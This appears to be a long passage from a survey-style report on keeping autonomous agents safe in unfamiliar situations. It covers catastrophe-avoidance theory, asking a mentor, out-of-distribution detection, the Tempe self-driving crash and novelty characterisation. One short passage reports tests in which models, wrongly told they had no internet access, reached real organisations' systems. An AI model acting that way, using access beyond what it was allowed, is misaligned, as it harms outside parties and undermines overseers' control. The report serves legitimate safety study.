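Suppose two worlds differ only in that the effects of the agent's two actions are swapped. The agent observes the same things in both before it acts, so it must choose the first action with the same probability p in both. It ends up in Hell with probability 1 − p in one world and p in the other, so in at least one of them the probability is at least one half. Thinking longer doesn't help, because the agent can't observe any difference between the worlds until after it has chosen.

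A small change to the example separates R1 from R2. Suppose the agent knows that one action gives a reward of 0.5 per step. The other action is untried. In one possible world it leads to a reward of 1 per step forever, and in the other it leads to 0 forever. An agent that sticks with the familiar action survives in both worlds, but in the better one it gives up half the possible reward at every step. An agent that tries the other action even once is stuck at 0 forever in the worse world. The agent can therefore guarantee its survival, but it cannot guarantee near-best performance in both worlds.

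This argument is about guarantees. If the agent knew that the untried action was good in 99 cases out of 100, it could weigh the risk, but in a situation it was not designed for, it may have no source for that figure. Real dangers also tend to give more warning than the example allows. Plaut and colleagues mention a person who becomes more careful with food after a bad but survivable case of food poisoning, and admit that their model leaves out this kind of learning.

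*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves a much more general result about strongly asymptotically optimal agents. In every computable environment, the expected future reward of such an agent converges to the best available from its current position. This requires the agent to keep trying everything, because some sequence of actions it has neglected might turn out to be better. With probability 1, any given event will then either happen or become impossible for the agent to bring about. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up destroyed or incapacitated. The proof assumes that no course of action earns near-maximal reward forever. It also sets no limit on how long the destruction or incapacitation takes, so an owner might retire the agent first.

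If an agent only has to act optimally from its current position, it can succeed even in a trap, because nothing better is available there. A robot that wrecked itself in its first minute would meet this standard. Plaut and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing the agent with a reference policy that starts in the same state but follows its own path. The agent's regret is the reference policy's total reward minus the agent's. If the reference policy reaches Heaven and the agent reaches Hell, the regret over T steps is T − 1.

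### Survival over many encounters

An agent in an open world has to survive a long series of first encounters. If sₜ is its chance of surviving encounter t, given that it survived the earlier ones, then its chance of surviving all n is

s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) bases its theory on this product. The encounters need not be independent, because each factor already takes the earlier encounters into account.

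Suppose an agent meets 20 unfamiliar situations a year and has a 98 per cent chance of surviving each. Its chance of surviving the year is 0.98²⁰, or about 67 per cent, and its chance of surviving five years is 13 per cent. To have a 99 per cent chance of surviving one year, it needs a chance of about 99.95 per cent in each situation (0.99^(1/20) ≈ 0.9995), which means a failure rate of about one in 2,000 instead of one in 50.

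Under R1, agents should "generally" avoid fatal outcomes. An agent that survives 98 per cent of unfamiliar situations arguably meets this requirement, yet it would last only two and a half years on average. The stricter limit, a failure rate below one in 2,000, is very hard to demonstrate. To show with 95 per cent confidence that an agent meets it, a developer would need about 6,000 unfamiliar situations in a row without a loss. One agent would take 300 years to encounter that many. Developers could invent situations for a test, but these would stop being unfamiliar once developers started training on them.

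An agent that faces a fixed risk of destruction in each encounter, however small, will eventually be destroyed. The risk has to shrink as the agent learns, quickly enough that the total over all encounters stays small. Most learning theory requires only that average regret per step goes to zero. A learner can meet that condition while its mistakes keep accumulating, for example from 100 in the first 10,000 steps to 1,000 in the first million. This is acceptable for recommending films, but not when each mistake might be fatal.

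### Asking a mentor

An agent can get around the impossibility if it can ask someone who already knows which actions are safe. In the 2024 model of Plaut and colleagues, the agent receives an input at each step and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. The agent's regret is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe over all T steps minus the agent's chance. As T grows, this total regret, not just the average per step, should go to zero, and the number of questions should grow more slowly than T so that the agent gradually becomes self-sufficient.

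The mentor's answers must apply to similar inputs, or the agent would have to ask every time. Plaut and colleagues call this assumption local generalisation. If the agent faces input x and copies the action the mentor chose at x′, its chance of avoiding catastrophe differs from the chance under the mentor's action for x by at most L‖x − x′‖, a constant L times the distance between the two inputs.

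Even this isn't enough in general. They prove that any agent whose number of questions grows more slowly than T can, in the worst case, become almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided. The proof divides the range of inputs into many sections, each with its own safe action, so an answer in one section gives no information about the next. With 10,000 sections, two possible actions, a million steps and 1,000 questions, the agent must guess in at least nine-tenths of the sections, and about half of its guesses are wrong. If L = 1, each wrong guess carries an average risk of only one in 40,000. After 450,000 wrong guesses, the chance of survival is about one in 77,000.

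The positive result therefore needs a limit on how complicated the mentor's policy can be. The agent must know a class of policies that includes the mentor's, and the class must be simple enough that it could be learned if mistakes were harmless. To limit the number of mistakes, the algorithm gives each candidate policy a weight, lowers it when the candidate disagrees with the mentor, and usually acts on a candidate drawn according to these weights. To limit the harm from each mistake, it first measures the distance from the current input to the nearest earlier one for which the mentor chose the same action, and asks the mentor if this distance is too great. It also asks at random now and then to keep the weights up to date.

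For inputs described by n numbers, the bounds are of the following order:

Regret: (dL/σ) · T^(−1/(2n+1)) · log T

Questions: T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) · ((d/σ) log T + Dⁿ)

Here d measures the complexity of the policy class, σ measures how spread out the inputs are, and D is the greatest distance between inputs. Regret goes to zero, but very slowly. With n = 10, the factor T^(−1/21) is still about 0.52 after a million steps, so the bound guarantees almost nothing within a normal operating lifetime.

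The 2024 paper dealt only with avoiding catastrophe and left open whether an agent could also earn a high reward. In their 2025 paper, Plaut and colleagues prove that it can. Earlier guarantees of this kind assumed a finite number of states, so an agent could eventually ask about every one. The new result allows infinitely many, which suits an open world better. The proof splits regret into the loss from reaching worse states than the mentor would and the loss from acting worse than the mentor in the states reached. Both stay small if copying the mentor's answer from a nearby state leads to nearly the same next states as the mentor's own choice would.

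Ignoring other factors, regret and the number of questions now grow no faster than T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Over a million steps, this means questions on 3 per cent of steps for n = 1, 53 per cent for n = 10 and 93 per cent for n = 100. These are upper limits, and a real agent might ask far fewer questions. Plaut and colleagues suggest that existing data could replace many of the questions, but they say the algorithm is not ready for practical use.

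The assumptions are also demanding. The agent must measure distances between states perfectly, which is equivalent to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations. It must observe the whole state, although R4 (partial observability) is needed because agents can't. The guarantee is only as good as the mentor, who must also always be available. For high-stakes uses with no mentor who is almost always safe, the 2024 paper suggests that it may be better to avoid the application. I think the theorem supports that conclusion, but following it would rule out many of the remote missions for which people most want autonomous machines.

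### Assuming the worst

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) presents an idealised agent that avoids disasters nobody has described to it. The agent considers many models of the world and updates their probabilities as it observes. It selects models from the most probable down until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β, say 95 per cent. It then follows the policy whose worst-case expected reward across those models is highest.

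Suppose the agent has never caused a battery fire. Its collection of models contains the true model of the world and a twin that makes identical predictions until a fire occurs, then predicts zero reward forever. No observation before a fire can distinguish the two. If β is high enough, the twin stays among the models the agent considers, so any plan that would start a fire has a worst-case value of zero. The agent chooses another plan, or defers to a mentor if every plan has a worst-case value of zero.

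The argument works for any event that the models are able to detect. If w is the probability that the agent initially gives the twin, the chance that the agent never causes the event for the first time by its own choice is at least

1 − (1 − β)/w.

With w = 0.001, setting β to 0.99 gives a negative number, which guarantees nothing. For a 99 per cent guarantee, β must be 0.99999, which makes the agent so pessimistic that it takes very unlikely models seriously.

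The agent also avoids good surprises as readily as bad ones, so the mentor must try new things first. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's performance eventually at least matches the mentor's and that its chance of asking the mentor goes to zero, but they give no rate for either. They also point out that a supervisor who watches for danger may fail to recognise a sequence of actions that leads to it, even if he would never take that sequence himself. An agent therefore has reason to ask what the mentor would do, not only whether its own plan looks safe.

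The main drawback is the amount of computation required. The guarantee depends on the true model being in the collection. A collection large enough to make this a safe assumption is too large for any real computer, so a practical agent would use a much smaller one. None of its models is likely to describe a situation outside the design scope, so the guarantee may fail where the agent most needs it.

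### Keeping a way back

Moldovan and Abbeel let an agent explore only places it can probably return from. They call an exploration policy δ-safe if, whenever someone recalls the agent, some return policy can bring it home with probability at least δ.

Labelling states as safe or unsafe isn't enough to distinguish safe policies from disastrous ones. Moldovan and Abbeel give an example in which one of each passes through the same state and takes the same action there. An agent also needs to know how to get home. Suppose it has two equally likely maps, and the way home is along the upper path on one and the lower path on the other. There is certainly a way home, but the agent doesn't know which path it is.

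Deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case efficiently. Moldovan and Abbeel use a stricter condition that a computer can check quickly. It rejects some safe policies, so the agent may leave some places unexplored. Even so, in simulations that included Martian terrain, their method explored better than classical methods that ignored traps.

Like pessimism, the method relies on the agent's beliefs about how the world behaves, which may be wrong in an unfamiliar situation. The guarantee also weakens over repeated trips. If δ is 98 per cent and the agent makes 20 separate trips, each ending in a recall, the guaranteed chance of returning from all of them is only about 67 per cent. Some missions also justify an irreversible step. A rescue robot may be right to drop into a collapsed cellar that it cannot climb out of if it can free someone there.

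### When waiting is dangerous

All three approaches are easiest to apply when the agent can pause without making things worse. Suppose a driverless car stops on a railway crossing because its software has no feature for a large sheet of foil lying just beyond the tracks. Another car blocks the road behind. The driverless car can drive over the foil, or stay on the tracks and ask a remote operator, who takes 30 seconds to reply.

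Suppose driving over the foil carries a 1 per cent risk of serious harm. If trains arrive at random, every ten minutes on average, the chance that one arrives during a 30-second wait for an answer is about 5 per cent. Asking can remove at most the 1 per cent risk, so the car should drive on. If a train comes only every six hours on average, the risk of waiting is about 0.14 per cent, and the question is probably worth asking. The foil is equally strange in both cases, but the risk of waiting differs, so the car must know or estimate that risk.

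In Plaut and colleagues' model, the mentor's answer arrives before the state changes, so asking takes no time, but an agent on the crossing has to stay on the tracks while it asks. Cohen and Hutter's agent has a related problem if one of its models predicts that a train is about to come and another predicts that the foil hides something deadly. If every option then has a worst-case value of zero, the agent defers to its mentor and so stays where it is.

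Reversible exploration is a better guide, though mostly before the car reaches the tracks. A car that always kept a way out would not enter the crossing until there was clear space on the far side, which is what learner drivers are taught to do. Once it is on the tracks, its chance of getting away falls with every second, so under the same rule it should leave while it can. But the rule leads to these actions only if the car's model includes the trains. Otherwise, the car will treat stopping on the crossing as no more dangerous than stopping anywhere else on the road.

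### Protecting the agent or the people around it

Suppose the car is empty, a train is approaching, and a group of pedestrians stands where the foil was. Like the drone above the crowded square, the car could save itself by endangering people, and a strict reading of R1 favours that. But if the car stays on the tracks, the collision could injure people on the train.

The mathematics behind R1 applies to harm to others as well as to the machine. The 2024 paper by Plaut and colleagues counts any irreparable harm as a catastrophe, and its examples include serious medical errors, which leave the agent unharmed. The theorem by Cohen and colleagues also applies to any event. An agent that explores without limit will therefore eventually either injure a bystander or become unable to, just as it will eventually destroy or incapacitate itself.

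Counting all these harms in a single probability, though simple, would treat a scrapped car and a dead pedestrian as equally bad. A better rule would limit the risk to people and have the agent choose, within that limit, the option it is most likely to survive. If every option exceeds the limit, as may happen on the crossing, the agent should choose the one that endangers people least.

There are good reasons to value the agent's survival. It may be carrying passengers, and a vehicle alone on the sea floor has nobody else to protect. An agent can also detect damage to itself more reliably than harm to others, especially in a situation it doesn't understand. This is the most serious objection to putting people first, because a limit on the risk to people does nothing if the agent fails to notice them. It calls for better sensing and more caution wherever people might be present, but it doesn't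 justify a car driving into pedestrians it has already seen.

R1 would need only a small change: it could ask agents to avoid irreparable harm, to people first and then to themselves.

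## Recognising that a situation is outside the design scope

An agent can protect people and itself in an unfamiliar situation only if it notices that something is wrong. Plaut and colleagues' guarantees assume that the agent can measure perfectly how far a situation lies from the ones it knows. Real agents have to estimate this from limited sensors, and they have to do it in time. If detection takes d seconds, the response takes r seconds and the harm is w seconds away, an alarm helps only when

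d + r < w.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's self-driving software killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs to within a tenth of a second what the software registered.

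Radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, and the software classified her as a vehicle. Over the next four seconds, based mostly on lidar, which measures distance with laser light, it changed the label to "other" (used for unknown objects), then to vehicle, then back and forth between the two, then to bicycle. It never classified her as a pedestrian. The system reported no sensor failure, but it lacked a feature to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

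Each time the classification changed, the software ignored the object's earlier positions, so it could not work out that the pedestrian was moving across the road. It also treated any "other" object as stationary and disregarded it unless it was directly in the car's path. Classifying an object as unknown therefore made the car less likely to avoid it. An object that is labelled a vehicle, then unknown, then a bicycle within three seconds is probably something the software cannot represent, and a simple count of reclassifications would have detected this.

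The software registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. It then delayed braking for one second, because Uber worried that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres and expected the human operator to take over. The operator was looking down towards where she had put her phone, and the software did not alert her when the delay began. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety procedures as a contributing factor.

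The recorded speeds and the software's braking limits give a rough deadline for braking. The car needed about 42 metres to stop, and it was that far from the woman about 2.2 seconds before impact. An alarm within the first three seconds after the radar contact would have left enough room to stop, but the software registered the emergency a second too late.

The deadline also depends on the response, because a car doesn't have to stop completely if the person has time to walk clear. Volvo, the car's manufacturer, simulated its own emergency braking system, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The simulated system braked 1.4 seconds before impact and avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so the real system might have done worse.

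### How detectors work

A detector reduces the present situation to a number and raises an alarm when the number crosses a threshold. The simplest detectors use the confidence of a trained classifier. The classifier gives each class k a raw score zₖ and converts the scores into probabilities:

pₖ = e^(zₖ) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ)

With three classes and scores of 4, 1 and 0, the highest probability is about 0.94. The detector raises an alarm if the highest probability falls below a chosen value, such as 0.7. Other detectors measure how far the input's internal features lie from those of the training examples, or use a separate model to estimate how probable the input is under the training data. These detectors can recognise unfamiliar values of familiar features, such as a much tighter bend than any in training. If the network has no feature for something, they can detect it only if it disturbs the features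 the network does have.

A second approach compares several models that developers have trained on the same data from different random starting points. The training data force the models to give similar answers on familiar inputs, but elsewhere they may diverge. Their combined uncertainty, measured as entropy, has two parts:

uncertainty of the average prediction = average uncertainty of each model + disagreement

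Suppose two models classify a worn speed-limit sign. If both give "30" and "80" equal probability, the total uncertainty is one bit and the disagreement is zero, because both models treat the sign as ambiguous. If one gives "30" a probability of 1 and the other gives "80" a probability of 1, the total is still one bit, but all of it is disagreement. The second result is better evidence that the models lack relevant training data.

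Detectors can also use a world model, which predicts the next state, s′, from the current state, s, and the agent's action, a. After acting, the agent observes the result and calculates how surprising it was, −log P(s′ | s, a). If a camera sees an ordinary road but the car slides much further than predicted, the surprise is high even though the software has no feature for ice. *Guaranteeing Out-of-distribution Detection In Deep RL Via Transition Estimation* (Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea, and defines a change of state as out of distribution if its probability in deployment differs from its probability in training.

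The drawback is that the agent must act before it can learn anything, and in a fail-hard environment that action may cause the accident it needed to avoid. A single surprising result may also be noise. WorldCloner, an agent that revises its world model, waits for repeated failed predictions before it adapts, which reduces false alarms but delays its response.

Gradual changes are harder to catch this way. Suppose a camera bracket bends by a hundredth of a degree per second. Each image differs only slightly from the last, but after ten minutes the view is off by six degrees. *Rethinking Out-of-distribution Detection For Reinforcement Learning* introduced test scenarios with anomalies correlated over time, and its results suggest that leading detectors fail on them.

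More elaborate detectors do not always perform better. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found no added benefit from comparing the probability of a change with the probability of the same change in reverse. A detector using the forward probability alone found anomalies sooner and scored higher on a combined measure of precision and recall, while two other standard measures showed no significant difference.

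Finally, a language model can judge from a description of the scene or a log of the agent's steps whether the situation is outside the design scope. Its training data may include the fact that snow hides lane markings even if the driving software was built without that information, so the model can catch some missing features. But it depends on the description, and one generated by the lane-follower's own perception software will not mention ruts. A two-second reply is fast enough for an agent booking a trip but would have been of little use in Tempe.

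For language-model agents, *TrajAD* (2026) argues that general-purpose judges lack the specialised knowledge to spot subtle faults in how an agent carries out a task. It therefore creates faulty runs artificially and trains a dedicated model to recognise a fault and locate the step where it occurs.

The table shows roughly what each kind of detector can catch.

| What the detector uses | Unfamiliar values | Missing feature | Missing sense |
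|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence, distance or density | Often | Only if it disturbs existing features | No |
| Disagreement among models | Often, if training data are limited | Only if it disturbs existing features | No |
| Violated predictions | Often, but only after acting | Often, through its effects | Sometimes, through its effects, and perhaps too late |
| Judgement by a language model | If the description includes them | Often, if the description includes the evidence | Only from background information, such as a map |

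### Uncertain is different from unknown

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that many popular detectors measure the wrong thing. A classifier can be confident in choosing among its labels even when none of them fits the input. For example, a classifier trained on cats and dogs may confidently label an aeroplane as a cat if the aeroplane has features that distinguish cats from dogs.

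A detector can mistake a new input for a familiar one, or the reverse. A classifier may be uncertain about a familiar input because the input is ambiguous. Li and colleagues examined photographs that fit more than one label, taken from the same collection as the classifiers' training data. The classifiers were much less certain about these than about other familiar photographs. Detectors scored only about 0.6 AUROC when distinguishing the ambiguous photographs from photographs of new kinds of objects. AUROC is the probability that a detector ranks a random new input as stranger than a random familiar one, so guessing scores 0.5.

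A model can give a confident answer to an unfamiliar input. Li and colleagues tested confidence-based detectors on 14 image models, with thresholds set to accept 95 per cent of familiar images. On average, the detectors also accepted more than 60 per cent of unfamiliar images. They found the same problem in a language model trained to judge how two sentences are related. The model was 96.3 per cent accurate on the kind of data it was trained on, but the detectors accepted more than 90 per cent of the examples from two other datasets as familiar.

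Measuring distance between features has a related weakness. A network trained to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks did not need to learn the features that separate cats from dogs. When Li and colleagues tested it on dogs, a distance-based detector scored 0.537, barely better than chance. The lane-follower in snow has the same problem, because a feature that its training never required cannot contribute to the distance.

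Disagreement among models is meant to measure missing experience, but it measures uncertainty about which model fits the training data, and that uncertainty shrinks as the data grow. With unlimited data on familiar cases, the models would agree completely, even though there would still be things they had never seen. Li and colleagues observed this in a small experiment with three classes, where detection got worse as they added familiar training data.

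Estimating how probable an input is doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose familiar readings follow a bell curve centred on 0, and unfamiliar ones follow an equally wide curve centred on 2. A perfect model of the familiar readings gives −2 and 2 the same probability, although a reading of 2 is far more likely to be unfamiliar. A model that wrongly placed the centre far to the left would fit the familiar data badly but would better rank readings by how likely they are to be unfamiliar. To choose a good score for detecting unfamiliar inputs, developers also need to know something about those inputs.

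Designers could train the classifier on examples of unfamiliar cases labelled "anything else". Li and colleagues tried this with a network that distinguished keyboards from porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as the examples. The network then correctly labelled bottles and cans "anything else", but not hamsters and mice, which were closer to its familiar classes. This suggests that a dedicated judge of the kind *TrajAD* proposes will be most reliable on faults that resemble the invented ones it was trained on.

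Teaching a model to doubt unusual inputs can also make it worse at handling them. In another experiment, Li and colleagues trained an image classifier to be uncertain about a set of outliers. The classifier got better at detecting most kinds of new objects, but its accuracy on altered images of familiar objects fell by more than 10 per cent. A lane-follower trained this way might lose its ability to drive through light snow, which would make it worse at R7 (perseverance).

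These experiments used separate images and texts, whereas an agent observes a continuous sequence and can test its predictions by acting, so Li and colleagues' criticism applies less directly to world models. It does apply to an agent that treats low confidence as its only sign of novelty. Wray and colleagues hope that quick judgements of a situation's novelty and its effect on the agent's goals will help to distinguish uncertain outcomes from unknown situations, but they have not tested this.

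### When detection is learnable

The difficulty of choosing a score without knowing the unfamiliar cases has a mathematical counterpart. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, extend their 2022 work on when detection is possible at all. A learner receives only familiar examples and then faces a mixture in which a share α of the inputs is unfamiliar. If it only has to separate the two groups, its risk is

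R = (1 − α) × false-alarm rate + α × miss rate.

Detection is learnable if some algorithm's risk approaches the lowest achievable risk as its training examples increase, for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions under consideration.

Fang and colleagues prove that detecting unfamiliar inputs cannot be learned from familiar examples alone if any pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions is allowed. When the two distributions overlap, the same input can come from either, and the best verdict on it depends on how often each happens. Familiar examples contain no information about that. Even if only non-overlapping pairs are allowed, they find that a standard type of neural network can learn detection for all of them only if the number of possible inputs is finite. A digital camera can produce only finitely many images, but far too many for this to help in practice.

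Fang and colleagues find that detection is learnable under stronger assumptions, such as when unfamiliar images differ clearly from familiar ones in both content and style. They conclude that we should not expect one detector to work everywhere.

*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) relaxes the definition of learnability by letting an algorithm use as many examples as a particular case requires, even if no limit can be set in advance. This makes OOD detection learnable in several cases that otherwise seem unlearnable. But the paper also proves that a lack of overlap between the familiar and unfamiliar distributions is still not enough, because infinitely many pairs of distributions fit any finite set of examples. An input that falls between two training examples could therefore be either familiar or unfamiliar.

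A detector can learn to recognise unfamiliar inputs reliably if there is a guaranteed gap between them and familiar ones. Suppose every unfamiliar input lies more than a distance τ from every familiar one. The detector can then safely accept any input within τ of a training example and raise an alarm for the rest. As examples accumulate, the accepted region grows to cover the familiar inputs, and the false alarm rate falls towards zero. If the familiar inputs also fit within a known range, developers can calculate beforehand how many examples they need.

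The number of examples needed can be enormous. If a car's only feature is speed, from 0 to 100 mph, and τ is 5 mph, about 20 well-placed examples are enough. Ten features that each need 20 intervals give about ten trillion combinations. Real data usually occupy only a small part of such a space, which may be one reason detectors often do reasonably well in practice despite the pessimistic theory. Garov and Chaudhuri likewise suggest that real data and common test sets may have convenient properties.

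The main problem for an agent in an open world is that no one can guarantee that every unfamiliar situation will look different from every familiar one by at least a margin τ. Developers can assume this, but then the detector for unfamiliar situations has a design scope of its own, and it can fail without warning when the agent leaves that scope.

### Hidden evidence and missing senses

R4 (partial observability) requires an agent to compensate for what its sensors do not show. Sometimes the evidence is only temporarily out of view. If pallets hide half of an oil spill, a forklift can move to get a better angle, use a camera on the wall, or slow down so that more evidence arrives before it has to commit to an action. Slowing down increases w in the earlier inequality.

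Memory also helps, because an agent can tell which way a person is walking from a series of positions but not from a single one. The software in Tempe ignored the earlier positions after each reclassification. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history even when its classification changes.

A missing sense is more serious. For the agent near a volcano that cannot tell lava from rock, the overlap in Fang and colleagues' theory is physical: both materials produce the same reading. By Bayes' rule,

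P(lava | reading) = P(reading | lava) × P(lava) / P(reading).

If the reading is equally likely for lava and rock, the probability of lava given the reading is still P(lava), the probability the agent started with. A better detector using the same sensor cannot change that, however much training data it has.

If an agent's sensors cannot distinguish lava from other dark patches, it has to rely on indirect evidence, such as a map that shows a volcano. If one dark patch in 50 near the volcano is lava, compared with one in a million elsewhere, the agent should avoid dark patches there. Other vehicles turning round would also be a clue, as would rising tyre temperature, though that might come too late. To use this evidence, the agent needs some record of what its sensors cannot distinguish, and its builders can provide one only for the limits they know about.

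An agent that works through text and software tools relies partly on its instructions, rather than sensors, to learn what situation it is in, and those instructions can be wrong. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which the company's models were wrongly told they had no internet access. The models reached real organisations' systems and mostly treated them as part of the exercise.

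### What an alarm may trigger

Better detection of unfamiliar events does not necessarily make an agent safer. *Can you trust your Agent?* (Haider, Roscher and colleagues, 2024) sets out several definitions of an unknown event for reinforcement-learning agents and compares detectors experimentally. Harmless unfamiliar events were very difficult to distinguish from potentially unsafe ones, and standard evaluations could be misleading, depending on how an unknown event was defined.

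Whether a detector's alarm is correct depends on how "unknown" is defined. Suppose a warehouse repaints its shelves, and this doesn't affect how safely an autonomous forklift operates. An alarm is correct if "unknown" means any difference from training, but false if it means a difference that makes the forklift's policy dangerous. A detector can therefore score well under the first definition without being useful for preventing accidents.

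Even a detector that is accurate under the right definition will produce mostly false alarms if out-of-scope situations are rare. Suppose one decision in 10,000 is outside the design scope, and a detector catches 95 per cent of these but raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of the rest. In a million decisions, 100 are out of scope, and the detector catches 95 of them. It also raises 9,999 false alarms on the other 999,900, so only 95 of its 10,094 alarms, or about 0.94 per cent, are correct.

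A car that makes ten decisions a second would get a false alarm about every ten seconds. The false-alarm rate would have to fall from one in 100 to about one in 10,500 for half of the alarms to be right at the same sensitivity. The image detectors that Li and colleagues tested were much less accurate than the one in this example. With 5 per cent false alarms and a sensitivity below 40 per cent, at most one alarm in about 1,250 would be right.

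An agent that stopped at every alarm would rarely finish a task. If each alarm went to a person, that person would soon learn to ignore them, as *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* also points out. Uber's one-second delay was meant to address this problem, but it also applied when the danger was real.

The more harm a needless response would cause, the more evidence the agent should need before making it. In the example, there are about 105 false alarms for every correct one. Acting on every alarm is worthwhile only if a correct response prevents more than 105 times as much harm as a needless one causes. Looking again, moving a camera or easing off the accelerator may well pass this test, but emergency braking on a busy road probably won't, unless the agent has other evidence of danger.

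A second check can supply that evidence. If another detector of the same accuracy makes its errors independently and is run on every alarm, it confirms about 90 of the 95 correct ones and only about 100 of the 9,999 false ones, so nearly half of the confirmed alarms are right. Two detectors that use the same camera will often make the same mistakes, so the improvement is likely to be smaller. It would be better to combine a detector based on images with one based on the car's movement. A second check also takes time and misses some real cases that the first detector caught.

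Context also helps, because unfamiliar situations are more common in some conditions than in others. If one decision in 100 is out of scope during heavy snow, about 49 per cent of the original detector's alarms in those conditions are correct. An agent could therefore respond more strongly to the same alarm when it detects heavy snow. This works only for conditions that someone has already linked to unfamiliar situations.

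The Tempe crash shows how much a mild response to weak evidence can achieve. By 4.2 seconds before impact, the software had already changed its classification of the woman twice. If the car had started braking then at 2 metres per second squared, less than a third of the maximum that Uber's software allowed, it would have reached her position more than a second later, at about 20 mph instead of 39. She might have been out of its way by then, and if not, a collision at that speed would have been far less dangerous.

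Braking gently for every doubtful object could also cause more rear-end collisions. Other vehicles ran into the back of Uber's self-driving test cars 25 times in the year and a half before the crash. The car would need to check for traffic behind it before slowing down, and then find out whether the strange object ahead was dangerous or something harmless, such as a plastic bag.

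## Working out what has changed and what it threatens

Suppose a driverless forklift brakes at the end of an aisle and slides half a metre further than its software predicted. This should raise an alarm, because the forklift's policy relies on its brakes. But the alarm doesn't identify the cause, and the right response depends on it. If there is oil on the floor, the forklift should avoid the aisle; if the brakes have worn down, it should stop work; and if the load is heavier than recorded, it should drive more slowly. After recognition has raised the alarm, characterisation has to determine which explanation is correct.

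Characterisation also includes judging what the cause means for the agent's safety, options and goals. If the brakes are failing, the forklift might hit someone, can no longer rely on an emergency stop, and will probably miss its deliveries. An agent can find the cause and still misjudge the consequences. Wray and colleagues warn that an agent will sometimes lack the knowledge or the time to assess a situation at all, so it also matters how little it can know and still act safely.

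### Describing an unknown object

*Self-Initiated Open World Learning for Autonomous AI Agents* (Liu, Robertson and colleagues, 2021) defines characterising a novelty as describing it in terms of what the agent already knows. The agent chooses its response based on that description, and uses a default response if it cannot describe the novelty.

The main example is a self-driving car that meets an object it has never seen. The car needs to know whether the object is on the road, whether it is moving, and in which direction. If the object can move, the car may wait for it to leave. Knowing what kind of object it is adds little. A driver who can't tell a wallaby from a small kangaroo, for example, brakes for both. Uber's software in Tempe classified an object first and relied on that classification to predict its movement.

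Identifying an object helps when its identity predicts something the sensors cannot yet show. A motionless shape at the kerb ahead of a car could be a suitcase or a crouching child, and only the child might run out. For such cases, Liu and colleagues suggest comparing the object with known ones, so that if it looks like a pig, the car can react as it would to a pig.

They also want the agent to concentrate on what affects its task, so the car should ignore new objects in shops along the street. This saves effort, but it assumes the designers know which parts of a scene can affect the drive.

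Working out what has changed and what it threatens takes a lot of prior knowledge. Liu and colleagues describe a hotel robot that greets guests. It treats an unknown person with luggage as a new guest, ignores an unknown person without luggage, and tells the staff about anything else that moves. The robot would ignore a guest who left her suitcase in the taxi, which does little harm, but a self-driving car that classified people by an equally rough rule could kill someone.

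### Kinds of novelty

DARPA's SAIL-ON programme counted a situation as novel if it violated a stated or unstated assumption in the agent's model of the world. *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (Kejriwal and Thomas, 2025) describes a simulator that the programme used to test agents on altered versions of Monopoly, and sorts the alterations into class, attribute and representation novelties. *Methods and Mechanisms for Interactive Novelty Handling in Adversarial Environments* (Thai, Shen and colleagues, 2023) presents an agent built for the same game and deals with changes to actions, interactions and relations.

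| Kind of novelty | Example in Monopoly |
|---|---|
| Class | A new kind of building besides houses and hotels |
| Attribute | A different price, rent or colour for a property |
| Representation | The same properties in a scrambled order on the board |
| Action | Players may choose to stay in jail, but pay a fee whenever they receive rent |
| Interaction | One player may lend money to another |
| Relation | A player must build evenly on all properties of a colour |

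Langley's nine kinds also include changes to the environment, the goals and the context. In Monopoly, for example, the goal might change so that the richest player after 50 turns wins. The boundaries between the categories are not always clear. Kejriwal and Thomas are unsure whether a biased die belongs to a new class of object, and say that the distinction hardly matters in practice.

An agent that identifies a novelty's type still knows little about its consequences. In ordinary Monopoly, a player must own both blue properties, Boardwalk and Park Place, before building on either. If Boardwalk alone turns lime green, each property becomes its own colour group, and a player can build on either one after buying only that one. If both turn lime green, nothing important changes. Both changes are attribute novelties involving the same colour, but a good player would change strategy only for the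 first.

The consequences of a change also depend on the task. *Interactive Execution Monitoring of Agent Teams* (2011) discusses software that warns soldiers when events depart from a plan. If a squad is due at a point at 0700, how late it can be without endangering the plan depends on the mission. A person can often judge this from background knowledge, but the software needs much of that knowledge encoded.

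The types are more useful to testers, who need to cover many kinds of change. *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (Chadwick, Chao and colleagues, 2023) proposes mapping the possible novelties in military settings so that researchers can measure how well agents detect, characterise and accommodate them.

### Repairing the agent's model

An agent that plans with an explicit model of the world can work out what has changed by searching for the error in that model. *A Domain-Independent Agent Architecture for Adaptive Operation in Evolving Open Worlds* (Mohan et al., 2023) proposes HYDRA, a framework for such agents. Its models are written in PDDL+, a planning language that can describe both sudden changes, such as a valve opening, and continuous ones, such as a tank filling. HYDRA is designed to detect that the environment has departed from its usual setup, understand how, and adapt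 the model so that the agent can plan effectively again.

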